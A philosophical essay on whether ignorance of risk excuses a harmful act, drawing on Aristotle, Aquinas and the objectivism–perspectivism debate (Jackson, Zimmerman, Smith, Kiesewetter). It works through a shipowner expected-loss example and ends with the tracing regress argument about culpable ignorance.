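# Whether ignorance of risk excuses an agent, and which model of the world the agent is held to

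## What does it mean for ignorance of a risk to excuse?

A person is ignorant of a risk when they act without knowing how likely the act is to cause harm. People who have caused harm often plead such ignorance, in court and elsewhere. Philosophers study this plea as part of the epistemic condition for moral responsibility, which concerns what someone must know, believe or be able to find out to be rightly praised or blamed for an act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually pair this condition with a requirement that the person acted freely, and until around the turn of the 21st century they mostly considered the freedom requirement the harder of the two.

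Knowledge of a risk is hard to define, because "I did not know" can mean several things. Almost every shipowner knows that ships sink, but he may be wrong about how likely this ship is to sink on this voyage. The right estimate might be the one his own papers support, the one he would have reached by asking around, the one the best surveyor alive would have given him, or the one based on the true condition of the hull. Whether his ignorance excuses him depends on which of these estimates others may hold him to.

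### Wrong, to blame, punishable, liable to pay

A harmful act raises four separate questions. Was it wrong? Is the agent to blame for it? May the state punish the agent? Must the agent pay for the damage?

Whether an act was wrong, whether the agent is to blame, whether the state may punish the agent, and who should pay for the harm are separate questions that can have different answers. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing; she falls and breaks an arm. The act was wrong because it harmed her for no good reason. But if John thought the button was a light switch, he seems not to be to blame, unless the mistake was his own fault. Punishment also requires that the state has made the conduct an offence, and criminal lawyers separate recklessness (consciously taking an unjustified risk) from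 negligence (falling below the care a reasonable person would take, whether or not one saw the risk). Even if nobody is to blame for Mary's broken arm, someone has to bear the cost, and if John does not pay, Mary or an insurer does.

An excuse removes or reduces blame for an act without showing that the act was right, whereas a justification shows that the act was not wrong. John would have a justification if he had started the treadmill to throw Mary clear of a bullet. If he thought he was turning on the light, he has at most an excuse. With a justification he could do the same again, but with an excuse he has something to regret and a reason to stop as soon as someone tells him what the button does. Aristotle drew a version of this distinction between wrong and blame in the fifth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, available online as Cleveland State University's *Justice*. He held that a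 thing done can be unjust without being an act of injustice, if the person did not do it voluntarily.

Philosophers disagree about what makes an act wrong, and so about where excuse ends and justification begins. Suppose a host spoons arsenic into a guest's tea, with every reason to think it is sugar. In *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, Alvarez and Littlejohn describe this as wrongdoing with a good excuse. On a rival view, nobody can be obligated to do anything other than what they justifiably judge they ought to do. The host then did nothing wrong, so there is nothing to excuse, and ignorance works as what Alvarez and Littlejohn call a "crypto-justification". They reject this view because they think careful reasoning does not change a person's obligations. The two descriptions are easy to confuse because the host escapes blame on both, but the difference matters more when a third person has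 to decide whether to stop the host.

### What the agent was ignorant of

Ignorance of risk is ignorance of fact, which is distinct from ignorance of morality and of law. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* gives examples of factual and moral ignorance. In the first, a pilot begins take-off without knowing that the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still while the aircraft is parked, is still on. The second is the policemen of Battalion 101, who shot Jewish women and children at Józefów in 1942. They knew what they were doing; if they lacked any knowledge, it was that it was wrong. Gideon Rosen and some other philosophers argue that blameless ignorance excuses equally in both cases. Alvarez and Littlejohn defend the Asymmetry Thesis, that blameless ignorance of fact excuses in a way that ignorance of morality does not. They argue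 that someone who knows all the relevant facts and acts anyway fails to respond to the very things that make the act wrong, whatever that person believes about its moral status.

If the Asymmetry Thesis is right, whether an owner who sends out a bad ship is excused depends partly on whether his mistake was factual or moral. How likely the hull is to be rotten is a question of fact, but whether that likelihood is too high for a crew to bear is a moral question. An owner who had the odds right and wrongly thought them acceptable has made a moral mistake, even if he describes it as not realising that the voyage was "risky".

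Writers also disagree about what ignorance is. Traditionally it meant lack of knowledge, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recent authors mostly take it to mean lack of true belief. A case of Rosen's shows why. Dorfman poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a chemist who is notorious for selling sugar to would-be poisoners, but who this time sold him real arsenic. Dorfman had no good reason to trust the chemist, so he did not strictly know that the powder was arsenic, but nobody would excuse him for that. Likewise, a shipowner who suspects on a silly hunch that his hull is rotten, and is right, cannot plead afterwards that he did not really know.

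Philosophers disagree about how specifically the agent must have foreseen the harm. In the case of John and the treadmill, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some require John to have believed that Mary might break her arm, while others require only that he believed someone might get hurt. Many authors replace actual foresight with "reasonable foreseeability", which is a much larger change because it counts facts that never occurred to the agent.

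### Aristotle: through ignorance and in ignorance

Most later discussion descends from the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (in English as Standard Ebooks' *The Will*), where Aristotle distinguished acting *through* ignorance from acting *in* ignorance. A person acts through ignorance if the ignorance explains the act, as when a parent mistakes a son for an enemy, a fencer mistakes a sharp spear for one with a button on its point, or someone kills a patient with a drug meant to save him. A man who is drunk or in a rage acts in ignorance. He also does not know what he is doing, but the drink or the rage explains his act, and the ignorance only accompanies it.

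Ignorance earns pardon only when the agent acts through it, and Aristotle added three conditions. First, the ignorance must concern the particulars of the situation, such as who is affected and with what instrument. Ignorance of how one ought to live does not count, because vice consists in such ignorance. Second, the agent must not be responsible for the ignorance. Aristotle mentions laws that double the penalty for offences committed when drunk, because the man could have stayed sober, and he says that ignorance of a law does not avert punishment if one ought to know the law and easily can. Third, the agent must be sorry on finding out. Aristotle says that someone who is not sorry acted "not-voluntarily", which he distinguishes from acting against one's will.

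Regret is a strange thing to require, since it comes after the act and cannot alter what the agent knew. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas gave a better version of the condition in *The Summa Theologica* (English edition of 1947). Ignorance causes an act only if it takes away knowledge that would have prevented it. In his example, a man could reason that it is wrong to kill one's father, that the man before him is his father, and therefore that he must not kill him. If he doesn't know one of the premises, this reasoning can't restrain him. But a son who would strike even if he recognised his father is not acting through ignorance. Another article of the same work, online as Christian Classics Ethereal Library's *Whether ignorance causes involuntariness?*, considers a hunter who wants his enemy dead, shoots at what he takes to be a stag, and kills the enemy. The hunter did not know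 he was shooting at his enemy, but he would have been willing to kill him anyway.

Aquinas concluded that such ignorance does not excuse. One can doubt this in the hunter's case, because his wish to kill did not guide his shot, and blaming him for the killing looks like blaming him for his character. But the underlying test, whether the agent would have acted the same way had he known, is sound. An owner who would have sailed even with a damning survey is not excused by never having had one.

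In Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle also distinguishes two kinds of harm. A harm is a *misfortune* if it comes about contrary to reasonable expectation, and a *mistake* if it was not contrary to reasonable expectation but involved no vice. The distinction depends on what it would have been reasonable to expect, which may differ from what the agent actually expected.

### Vincible and invincible ignorance

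Catholic moral theology turned that measure into a doctrine. Aquinas distinguished nescience, the mere absence of knowledge, from ignorance, the lack of knowledge one has a natural aptitude to acquire. People have a duty to acquire only some of that knowledge. Everyone must know the general principles of right and what belongs to his own "duty or state", meaning his position in life, but nobody has a duty to know the theorems of geometry. Ignorance that study could not overcome is *invincible* and is never a sin. Ignorance that study could overcome is *vincible*, and is a sin if it concerns something the person had a duty to know.

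Ignorance is culpable only if the agent could have known and had a duty to know. A passenger could perhaps have learned about the ship's hull as easily as the owner, but she had no duty to. The word "invincible" suggests more than theologians meant by it. Delany (1910), in the Catholic Encyclopedia article *Ignorance* (reprinted by Catholic Answers), applies it to ignorance that remains after the agent has been as diligent as is morally possible and obligatory in the circumstances. Someone else may well have known what the agent did not. In Aquinas's example, an archer takes proper precautions but kills a passer-by, who knew he was on the road when the archer did not.

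Vincible ignorance can be more or less blameworthy. For Aquinas, a man who is ignorant because he was too lazy or too busy to study sins less than one who acts with full knowledge, because his will did not consent to the wrong directly. A man who keeps himself ignorant so that he can sin more freely does not sin less, and may sin more. The Holy See's modern *Catechism of the Catholic Church* teaches much the same. A person who took little trouble to find out what is true and good is culpable for the evil that follows. Evil done in invincible ignorance cannot be imputed to the person, but it "remains no less an evil", so the ignorance excuses the person without making the act right. The American bishops' edition, USCCB's *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, gives an everyday example of failing in the duty to find out, an accident that arises from ignorance of traffic laws.

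### World models and the five standards

An account of risk needs finer distinctions than those of Aristotle and Aquinas, who wrote as though one either knows a circumstance or does not. An agent's *world model* is the agent's picture of how things stand and of how likely each outcome of each act is. For every act *a* open to the agent and every outcome *o*, the model contains a probability P(*o* | *a*), the probability of the outcome given the act. If L(*o*) is the loss from the outcome, the expected loss of the act is the sum, over all outcomes, of P(*o* | *a*) × L(*o*). *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) lists five technical senses of "risk", and expected loss is the one that professional risk analysts normally intend. They take the probabilities to be objective frequencies or propensities. The probabilities in a world model may be only someone's degrees of belief, so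 two people can compute different expected losses for the same voyage even if neither makes an arithmetic error.

People seldom assign explicit probabilities to what they believe. Hansson points out that nobody could keep track of every uncertainty as a probability, so people treat most of them as settled ("this will not happen") and go back to treating them as probabilities when the stakes rise. A man who has checked a revolver will say he knows it is empty, but he will still object if someone points it at his head and offers to pull the trigger. Describing a person's beliefs with numerical probabilities is therefore an idealisation, though a useful one for comparing standards.

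In an invented case, a shipowner can send an old ship to sea as she is or repair her first for 200, with all sums in thousands of pounds. The case borrows its ship from the Victorian philosopher W. K. Clifford, whose shipowner talked himself into trusting a bad vessel. If the hull is rotten and he doesn't repair it, the ship will sink with probability 0.4, at a loss of 10,000. That figure represents the harm to everyone aboard and ashore, though pricing lives this way is crude. A sound hull never sinks, and repair makes any hull sound. For now, the case leaves out the option of having the hull inspected first.

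If *p* is the probability of rot, the ship sinks with probability 0.4*p*, and the expected loss from sailing is 0.4 × *p* × 10,000 = 4,000*p*. Repair is the cheaper act whenever that exceeds 200, which is to say whenever *p* is above 0.05. Now *p* depends on whose model one uses:

| Standard | Probability of rot | Probability of sinking | Expected loss from sailing | Cheaper act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
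| The agent's beliefs: what the owner actually thinks | 0.002 | 0.0008 | 8 | Sail |
| The agent's evidence: what his own papers support | 0.03 | 0.012 | 120 | Sail |
| The evidence he should have had: what asking in the trade would have shown | 0.1 | 0.04 | 400 | Repair |
| The best knowledge available to anyone: the finest surveying of the day | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1,200 | Repair |
| The facts: the hull is rotten | 1 | 0.4 | 4,000 | Repair |

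Someone who knew every fact would know whether the ship will sink on this voyage, and would put the loss at either 10,000 or nothing. In the example, the state of the hull counts as a fact, while the weather is left to chance.

Sailing has the lower expected loss on the owner's own evidence, but not on the evidence he should have had. Suppose he carelessly never opened his papers. Reading them would have raised the expected loss from sailing from 8 to 120, which is still lower than the loss from not sailing, so by Aquinas's test this ignorance did not cause the voyage. His failure to ask others in the trade did cause it, provided he would have heeded the answer. The larger figures lower in the table make sailing look worse without changing what he should do. An owner who had asked, put the probability of rot at 0.1 and sailed anyway would have little excuse in not knowing that the hull was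 in fact rotten. He would resemble the man in Aquinas who strikes a stranger and discovers that he has struck his father, because he knew enough to hold back even though he did not know how bad the act was.

This report uses *admissible model* to mean the world model by which others rightly judge an agent's handling of a risk; the term is not established. The admissible model can differ across the four questions. The Holy See's catechism in effect uses one model to judge whether an act was evil and another to judge whether to impute it to the agent. On that teaching, the voyage was an evil because the hull was rotten, and whether it is the owner's fault depends on the probability of 0.1 he would have reached if he had taken the trouble to ask.

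## Which evidence decides what an agent ought to do about a risk?

An agent needs an excuse only if the act was wrong, so before asking whether ignorance of a risk removes blame, we have to ask whether it changes what the agent ought to have done. *Objectivism* is the view that what an agent ought to do depends on the facts, whether or not the agent knows them. *Perspectivism* is the view that it depends on what the agent believes, knows or has evidence for. The two views disagree about which model of the world determines whether an act was wrong, and therefore about which acts need an excuse.

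### A wrong to excuse, or no wrong at all

Kiesewetter (2018), in *What kind of perspectivism?*, introduces the dispute with Day's End, a case invented by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. Billy comes home at nine every evening and flips the switch in his hallway. One evening, through a series of coincidences that nobody could have predicted, flipping the switch causes a small flash of lightning in the house next door, which badly burns his neighbour Alice. Thomson held that Billy was obligated not to flip the switch that evening. T. M. Scanlon and others hold that he was permitted to, because he could not have known that it would hurt anyone.

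Neither side blames Billy. Thomson holds that he did something wrong but has a perfect excuse. Kiesewetter points out that an objectivist must therefore accept that a person can violate a moral obligation while being entirely rational and blameless. Scanlon holds that Billy, given his ignorance, violated no obligation and so needs no excuse.

The choice also affects whether Alice can claim compensation from Billy. Michael Zimmerman, who has worked out perspectivism in more detail than most, holds that people have a right that others not impose risks on them, but no right that others not harm them. Littlejohn, in *Critical Notice: Living with Uncertainty*, says this seems to imply that people who cause harm owe no compensation unless the act was risky from their own point of view. Alice would then have no claim on Billy. That is hard to accept if compensation requires a wrong, though it may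 not require one.

Objectivists can allow some obligations to depend on what the agent knows. In Kiesewetter's example, a journalist ought to double-check a story, but she would not have to if she were certain of it. Objectivists deny only that an obligation disappears because the agent cannot see the considerations behind it.

Perspectivists differ over which part of the agent's perspective counts. On the simplest version, a person ought to do whatever she believes is best. Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, objects that people could then escape an obligation by not believing an inconvenient truth for which they have overwhelming evidence. The owner of the rotten ship, who has talked himself into a probability of 0.002, would be doing what he ought. Most of the debate therefore concerns a version based on the agent's evidence. The views can seem evenly matched.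 According to Zimmerman, in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, the British philosopher W. D. Ross proposed the objective view in one book and rejected it in a later one.

### Jackson's three drugs

Simple cases do not settle this question. Suppose a doctor has two pills, and all her evidence favours the one that will in fact kill the patient. Objectivists think she ought to prescribe the other pill, while perspectivists think she ought to follow her evidence. Fox (2019), in *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance*, finds both answers intuitive and expects appeals to intuition alone to end in stalemate. Objectivists also have a good explanation of why a doctor who prescribes the fatal pill seems to have behaved well, which is that she was trying to do what she ought to do but failed.

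Frank Jackson's drug case, which adapts an idea of Donald Regan's, takes that explanation away. Jill is a doctor whose patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. She knows that drug B will partly cure him and that without treatment his condition will become permanent. She also knows that one of drugs A and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but her evidence gives no hint which is which. In fact A is the cure. (Authors letter the drugs differently; here B is always the safe one.) Smith (2011), in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, sets out the values Zimmerman assigns to the outcomes:

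| Option | Possible outcomes | Expected value on Jill's evidence | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | Complete cure (50) or death (−100), each with probability 0.5 | 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25 | 50 |
| Drug B | Partial cure (40), certain | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | Complete cure (50) or death (−100), each with probability 0.5 | 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25 | −100 |
| No drug | Permanent illness (0), certain | 0 | 0 |

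Almost everyone thinks Jill should give B. On these values, A has the higher expected value only if 50*q* − 100(1 − *q*) exceeds 40, where *q* is her confidence that A is the cure. That requires *q* to be above 14/15, or about 93 per cent.

But if a doctor ought to do what is actually best, Jill ought to give A, and giving B is wrong. Worse, Jill can work out that giving B is wrong, because she knows that either A or C is better, though not which. If she is an objectivist and gives B, she deliberately does what she believes is wrong, whereas the doctor with two pills did wrong by accident.

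Zimmerman uses this to argue against objectivism. A conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be morally wrong, yet in Jill's position she would give B, even if she knew the correct theory of obligation. So the correct theory cannot imply that giving B is wrong. Objectivism does imply this, so it is not the correct theory.

Objectivists commonly reply by distinguishing what Jill ought to do from what others could blame her for. They say she would be to blame for gambling on A, even though A is in fact what she ought to give. Kiesewetter answers that this distinction does not help Jill choose. If rational people intend to do what they judge they ought to do, a rational objectivist in her place must intend not to give B, and must therefore accept an even chance of killing a man to clear up his skin.

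Peter Graham has a better reply. According to *The Zimmerman-Graham Debate on Objectivism versus Prospectivism* (2018), he argues that a conscientious person balances fulfilling her obligations against avoiding the worst wrongs, rather than caring only about whether an act is wrong. Leaving John with a partly cured rash is a small wrong and killing him is a terrible one, so Jill rightly prefers a small wrong for certain to an even chance of a terrible one. In his review of Zimmerman's 2014 book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Gideon Rosen does not think that Jackson's case refutes a similar reply, but he finds it odd to imagine Jill thinking "I know this is wrong, but . . ." as she hands over a benign drug.

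Zimmerman regards Graham's position as his own in different words. The 2018 paper on their debate sharpens this complaint by arguing that if Graham's theory prescribes different acts from Zimmerman's, the prescriptions are implausible, and if it prescribes the same acts, it doesn't seriously challenge Zimmerman's theory. This is persuasive about what Jill should do, but it doesn't settle how to describe her afterwards. On Graham's view, she has done a small wrong and has an excellent excuse, but that description fits her badly. Someone who has only an excuse normally has a reason to stop once she finds out what is wrong with her act, whereas Jill knows from the start that B is not the best drug and still has no reason to stop. In *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* (2021), Graham calls his own defence of objectivism tentative.

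Zimmerman's argument also has a weak point in its premise about conscientious people. Smith supposes that Jill's evidence makes objectivism 0.9998 probable. Jill then thinks that giving B is almost certainly wrong, but she should still give it. The same is true at 0.99998. Zimmerman allows a conscientious person to run these risks of wrongdoing, and Smith sees no reason why such a person could not make the same choice once the probability reaches 1. Spelman (2017), in *Review of "Ignorance and Moral Obligation"*, adds that Zimmerman never argues for the premise, so a convinced objectivist can reject it.

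One could also accept two answers, so that Jill *objectively* ought to give A and *subjectively* ought to give B, with nothing more to say about what she ought to do. Fox objects that a person who knows both still has to decide what to do, and needs a single "ought" to decide. This is a good objection in Jill's case, because she has to pick a drug. It has less force for people who look back on a harmful act, since they are not making the agent's choice and may want to know both how sensible the act was and how far it fell short of the best option.

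### The Prospective View

Zimmerman calls his own theory the Prospective View: a person ought to choose the option that is *prospectively* best, meaning the best bet given her evidence. To a first approximation, the value to maximise is

PV(*a*) = Σ pr(*O*ᵢ | *a*) × value(*O*ᵢ),

summed over the possible outcomes *O*ᵢ of the act *a*. This is the calculation of expected loss with gains counted as positive, and it gives 40 for drug B and −25 for A and C. Zimmerman does not insist on a simple weighted average, and he leaves room for other rules where the evidence yields no probabilities. He also sets aside the possibility that one body of evidence supports several reasonable probabilities, if the formula is to give a single answer.

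The values in the formula also depend on evidence. Rosen illustrates why with a variant of the drug case. Jill can prepare one complete cure by killing a dog and another by wiping out the last of an unremarkable species of lichen. A guru tells her that one of these acts would sacrifice something of immense importance, but won't tell her which. A third drug gives a partial cure without any such sacrifice. Jill knows all the ordinary facts and is unsure only about what matters, yet a conscientious doctor would again choose the partial cure. Zimmerman therefore replaces value(*O*ᵢ) with an average of the outcome's possible values, each weighted by its probability on the agent's evidence.

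This treats moral ignorance like ignorance of fact, contrary to the Asymmetry Thesis. Littlejohn objects with the example of a father who must choose between two vaccines for his daughter. Both protect equally well against cervical cancer, but one also protects against a sexually transmitted virus. The father counts the extra protection as a drawback because he wants her to fear premarital sex. If his moral evidence is bad enough, the Prospective View seems to imply that he ought to choose the worse vaccine. Littlejohn thinks one can know that he fails as a father without first working out what his evidence about values supports. The same question arises for an owner who misjudges how much danger a crew should bear. Jackson's case does not show that such an owner did no wrong, because Jill is ignorant only of fact.

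The formula also needs a theory on which acts can be better or worse. Kiesewetter points out that a Kantian asks instead whether everyone could rationally will the principle behind an act, and may already say that giving A is wrong because nobody could will that doctors gamble with patients' lives. Jackson's case is not a problem for this view, because the Kantian can believe in facts about rightness without believing that A is the right drug. Kiesewetter prefers to state perspectivism in terms of reasons. Jill has no access to the fact that A is the cure, so that fact gives her no reason to choose it, but the 50 per cent risk of killing John gives her a strong reason not to.

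### Harry, who has not done the sums

The drug case suggests that what Jill ought to do depends on evidence rather than the facts, but it doesn't show whose evidence counts, or how much of it. In his 2008 book, Zimmerman based the probabilities on the evidence an agent has, not on evidence she could get or would have had if she had investigated properly. Holly Smith showed that this standard can fail for the same reason as a standard based on the facts.

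In her example, Harry is a doctor whose patient Renee has a neurological tremor. He can do nothing, prescribe treatment F or prescribe treatment G. Whichever he chooses, the tremor may disappear (worth 10) or continue (−10). Renee may also lose the use of her right foot if he does nothing (−20), her left hand if he prescribes F (−100), or her right hand if he prescribes G (−150). The worst possible total is therefore −30 for doing nothing, −110 for F and −160 for G. Harry cannot estimate the probabilities. A reliable senior colleague tells him only that doing nothing would not maximise expected value.

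Smith supplies figures that the colleague might have in mind. If Renee goes untreated, the tremor has a 0.2 probability of disappearing and she has a 0.9 probability of losing the use of her foot, so the expected value is 2 − 8 − 18 = −24. With treatment F, the tremor has a 0.9 probability of disappearing and she has a 0.01 probability of losing the use of her left hand, so the expected value is 9 − 1 − 1 = 7. But Harry does not know these figures, and for all he can tell, either treatment may well cripple one of Renee's hands. Smith thinks that a conscientious doctor in Harry's position would do nothing, even while knowing that this is not the prospectively best option.

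Harry's case poses the same problem for the Prospective View that Jill's posed for objectivism, because he is conscientious in deliberately doing what the theory calls wrong. If Zimmerman's argument refutes objectivism, a parallel argument refutes the Prospective View in favour of Minimax, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Someone with too little information to apply even Minimax would need a still cruder rule. Smith concludes that Zimmerman's form of argument is defective, not that Minimax is the true theory of obligation. Her reason is that such an argument would overturn any theory that an agent might lack the information to apply.

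In Rosen's retelling, Harry's evidence does fix the probabilities, but he has not worked them out and must decide at once. We can therefore also distinguish lacking evidence from failing to think it through. Littlejohn gives a similar case, in which you are the doctor. Drug B is worth 40, and of two other drugs, one cures (80) and the other kills (−200). Your old statistics professor will tell you which is which if you solve a problem, but if you get it wrong, he will flip a mental coin to decide whether to tell you the truth. Alphatown supplies 40 per cent of a stock of widgets, and 3 per cent of its widgets are defective. Betaville supplies the other 60 per cent, and 6 per cent of its widgets are defective. You must work out how probable it is that a defective widget came from Betaville. You answer 75 per cent, and he says that drug A is the cure.

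Since 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.012) = 0.75, the answer is correct and your evidence entails that A is the cure. Littlejohn, who leaves the sum to the reader, thinks it would be crazy for someone bad at mathematics to rely on their answer. That depends on how bad they are. If *c* is the probability that you got the sum right, A is the cure with probability (1 + *c*)/2, and giving it has an expected value of 140*c* − 60, which exceeds 40 only if *c* is above about 0.71. But it is hard to say what should determine *c*. If it is just how confident you feel, then overconfident people ought to take risks that modest people with the same evidence ought not to take.

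In 2014 Zimmerman conceded the point about Harry and narrowed his standard to the evidence of which an agent has "availed" herself. The formula now takes its probabilities only from the justified degrees of belief she actually holds, so it leaves out beliefs that her evidence would justify but that she has not formed. If she has no such degrees of belief, some rule that doesn't use probabilities applies instead, and Harry is permitted to do nothing. The revision also partly answers Littlejohn's worry, because unjustified confidence in one's arithmetic no longer counts.

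### Does thinking change what one ought to do?

A drawback of Zimmerman's revision is that it makes obligations depend on how much thinking people happen to have done. Rosen imagines a person choosing in a hurry between two acts with the same possible benefit. One could be disastrous and the other is at worst neutral, so she concludes that she must do the safe one. Then she finds time to go over her evidence and sees that the risky one is more likely to bring the benefit and very unlikely to bring disaster, so she changes her mind. Most people would say that she was wrong at first about what she ought to do. On Zimmerman's revised view she was right both times, because her obligation changed while she was thinking.

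In Rosen's next case, you ask a well-informed guru which of two acts to choose, and he knows that one of them would be disastrous. If what you ought to do depends on your justified beliefs, his answer will be true whichever act he recommends, because your justified beliefs will then favour that act. This holds even if he perversely recommends the disastrous one. It is hard to see why anyone would consult him for such advice.

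A jury case shows how the revision affects people other than the agent. An innocent defendant's lawyer has refuted the prosecution's case, but unconscious racial bias leads the jurors to misjudge the evidence, and they convict. If the jurors' whole evidence set the standard, the defendant would plainly have had a right to be acquitted. On the revised view, one must first subtract the jurors' irrational beliefs and then ask whether acquittal was the best bet on what is left. Shipowners can also misread evidence. An owner who has read a damning survey report but never considered what it meant for the voyage has not availed himself of what it shows.

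Zimmerman can reply that his view does not recommend laziness, because people are often obligated to think harder or find out more. Rosen grants this but argues that the view gets the purpose of inquiry wrong. If you only wanted to know your obligations in Zimmerman's sense, you could drop your unjustified beliefs without replacing them and work out the answer from what remained. No conscientious person would be content with that if she could learn more. Rosen thinks she inquires because she wants to know what she was obligated to do whether or not she inquired.

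Kiesewetter's earlier paper suggests another explanation, that people look for better evidence because they care about things like the patient's health, and not only about finding out what they ought to do. He compares this to belief. Anyone who cares about truth will refuse to believe that a hidden coin landed heads, even if it did. Similarly, Jill can aim at the objective good without it determining which drug she ought to give. This seems right about motives, and it partly weakens Rosen's objection about the purpose of inquiry. It does not help with the woman who thinks again, because she gathers no new evidence and only understands better the evidence she already had.

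### Better-informed advice

Suppose Jill asks her colleague Jack what she ought to do, and he knows that A is the cure. He will tell her to give A. But if her obligations depend on her present evidence, it seems false that she ought to give A, so Jack cannot truthfully give her the only good advice.

Zimmerman at first treated such advice as untrue but morally justified, which makes Jack's helpful answer resemble a white lie. Others suggest that Jack uses "ought" in a different sense, relative to his own evidence. But then he would not be answering the question Jill had been asking herself. On hearing his answer, she might well say that she had been wrong about what she ought to do, which would make little sense if they had been discussing different questions.

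Kiesewetter argues that the problem comes from using the wrong evidence. People can have obligations today about what to do later. A promise made on Monday to help a friend on Friday binds from Monday on, and may already rule out leaving town on Tuesday. Kiesewetter accepts that what someone ought to do *now* depends on the evidence she has now, but holds that what she ought to do *later* depends on the evidence she would have by then if she did everything she had decisive reason to do in the meantime. Jill has decisive reason to listen to Jack. If she does, she will know that A is the cure by the time she treats John, so Jack is right when he tells her beforehand that she ought to give A.

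The standard demands less of Jill than acting on the best evidence she could possibly get. Suppose her evidence suggests spending the evening in the library, where there is nothing to find, while a former colleague she has no reason to telephone discovered the answer a few days ago. In the earlier paper, Kiesewetter holds that this discovery makes no difference to what Jill ought to do, because following her evidence at each step would never have led her to it. He objects similarly to a view Thomson adopted late in her career, roughly that what an agent ought to do depends on the facts that are or could be available to some human being. A doctor who held this view and knew that someone could tell the cure from the poison would again have to conclude that giving the safe drug was wrong.

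Zimmerman's 2014 answer is similar, but he takes Jill to be asking what she would be obligated to do if both she *and Jack* did everything they ought to in the meantime. Kiesewetter tests this with a case he calls Jackass, in which Jack knows which drug is the cure but only shrugs when Jill asks him. If Jack had behaved as he ought, Jill would have learned which drug to give, so on Zimmerman's reading she can already conclude that giving B is wrong. But a conscientious doctor would give B, so Zimmerman's own argument against objectivism also counts against his account of advice. Kiesewetter concludes that the only compliance that should matter is the agent's own. Jill ought to give B if Jack will not share what he knows or is out of earshot, or if she has good grounds to distrust him.

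Kiesewetter concedes that this makes the correctness of advice depend partly on whether the adviser chooses to share what he knows. A lying guru whom Jill has every reason to trust is therefore still an awkward case for him, as for other perspectivists. But unlike an account tied to Jill's present evidence, his can explain how she might be mistaken on Monday about what she ought to do on Friday, and how asking around can correct the mistake.

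### The owner with a poor model

These theories differ on what the shipowner ought to do. He never opened his papers or asked anyone in the trade, and repair is the better choice for him if the probability of rot is above 0.05.

| View | Probability of rot | What the owner ought to do |
|---|---|---|
| Objectivism | 1 | Repair |
| Perspectivism based on belief | 0.002 | Sail |
| Prospective View of 2008, if the unread papers count as evidence he has | 0.03 | Sail |
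| Prospective View of 2014, if his belief is unjustified | None | Depends on the rule that takes over; Minimax gives repair |
| Kiesewetter's view, while he still has time and decisive reason to ask | 0.1 | Repair |
| Kiesewetter's view, once it is too late to ask, if he has the papers' evidence | 0.03 | Sail |

A poor model helps the owner most if he is judged by his own beliefs, because he then does no wrong, however foolish they are. Zimmerman's revised view is less lenient than it first appears, because it disregards the owner's unjustified optimism and may leave him with no probabilities at all. In that case, a cautious rule requires him to repair the ship. Oddly, reading the papers could then remove that obligation, since sailing is the better choice at a risk of 0.03. Under objectivism, he must repair the ship whatever he believes, and only an excuse can distinguish him from an owner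 who knew that the hull was rotten.

Jackson's case is a good reason not to judge the owner's choice by the true state of the hull, which he could not see. It is no reason to judge him by the evidence he had rather than the evidence he ought to have collected. Harry's case is a reason not to extend the argument further, since the same reasoning would justify cruder standards the more ignorant an agent is. Kiesewetter's view fits the owner best while there is still time to ask, because it holds him to what proper inquiry would have shown. Whether he had to ask at all depends on his duty of inquiry, the obligation to gather information before acting.

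The result in the last row of the table is harder to accept. If the owner lets the week go by without asking, he ought to sail when he is on the quay with no time left, because the evidence he has by then supports sailing. His failure to ask has changed what he ought to do, to his own advantage and at the crew's risk. Anyone who blames him for the voyage then has to show that he was at fault earlier, when he could still have asked, and that his ignorance on the quay was culpable.

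## When is an agent to blame for not knowing?

People often answer a plea of ignorance by pointing to something the person did earlier. A host who mistakes arsenic for sugar has an excuse if someone secretly planted it in his sugar bowl. But *On Rosen's MR Skepticism* (2009), a blog post on Gideon Rosen's work, points out that he is at fault if he routinely stores arsenic in unlabelled sugar bowls, even though he is just as ignorant when he pours the tea.

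Storing arsenic like this is what Holly Smith calls a *benighting act*, an act or omission that leaves a person ignorant later. In an example from Clarke's *Ignorance, Revision, and Commonsense*, a clinician knows that she should check the patient's chart and the blood's label just before a transfusion, but she decides not to bother. They plainly show that the blood is the wrong type, but she starts the transfusion with no idea that she is doing anything wrong. If she is to blame for the transfusion, that is because she is to blame for skipping the check. Her blame for the transfusion would then be *indirect*, because it depends on her blame for something else, while her blame for skipping the check would be *direct*. Philosophers call this way of explaining blame *tracing*.

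Michael Zimmerman, Rosen and Neil Levy accept this explanation, and they argue that it leaves very little of our ordinary blame standing.

### The regress argument

Their argument runs as follows:

1. A person who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame for it only if he is to blame for the ignorance.
2. Nobody can simply decide what to believe, so a person is to blame for his ignorance only if it came from a benighting act for which he is to blame.
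3. The conditions for blame are the same for a benighting act as for any other act. He is directly to blame for it only if he knew at the time that it was wrong.
4. If he did not know that, he was acting out of ignorance again, and he is to blame only if an earlier benighting act explains this further ignorance.
5. The chain must start somewhere, and it can start only with an act that the person knew to be wrong.

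If it never occurred to the shipowner that his hull might be rotten, he is to blame for the voyage only if he is to blame for not having thought of rot. Perhaps he never asked anyone in the trade about old hulls. But if he didn't realize that he ought to ask, we have to look for an earlier failure. Perhaps he had stopped going to the meetings where owners discuss such things. Unless he knew that he ought to keep going, we have to look further back still. He is to blame only if we eventually reach a moment when he did something he judged he ought not to do, which philosophers call *akrasia*.

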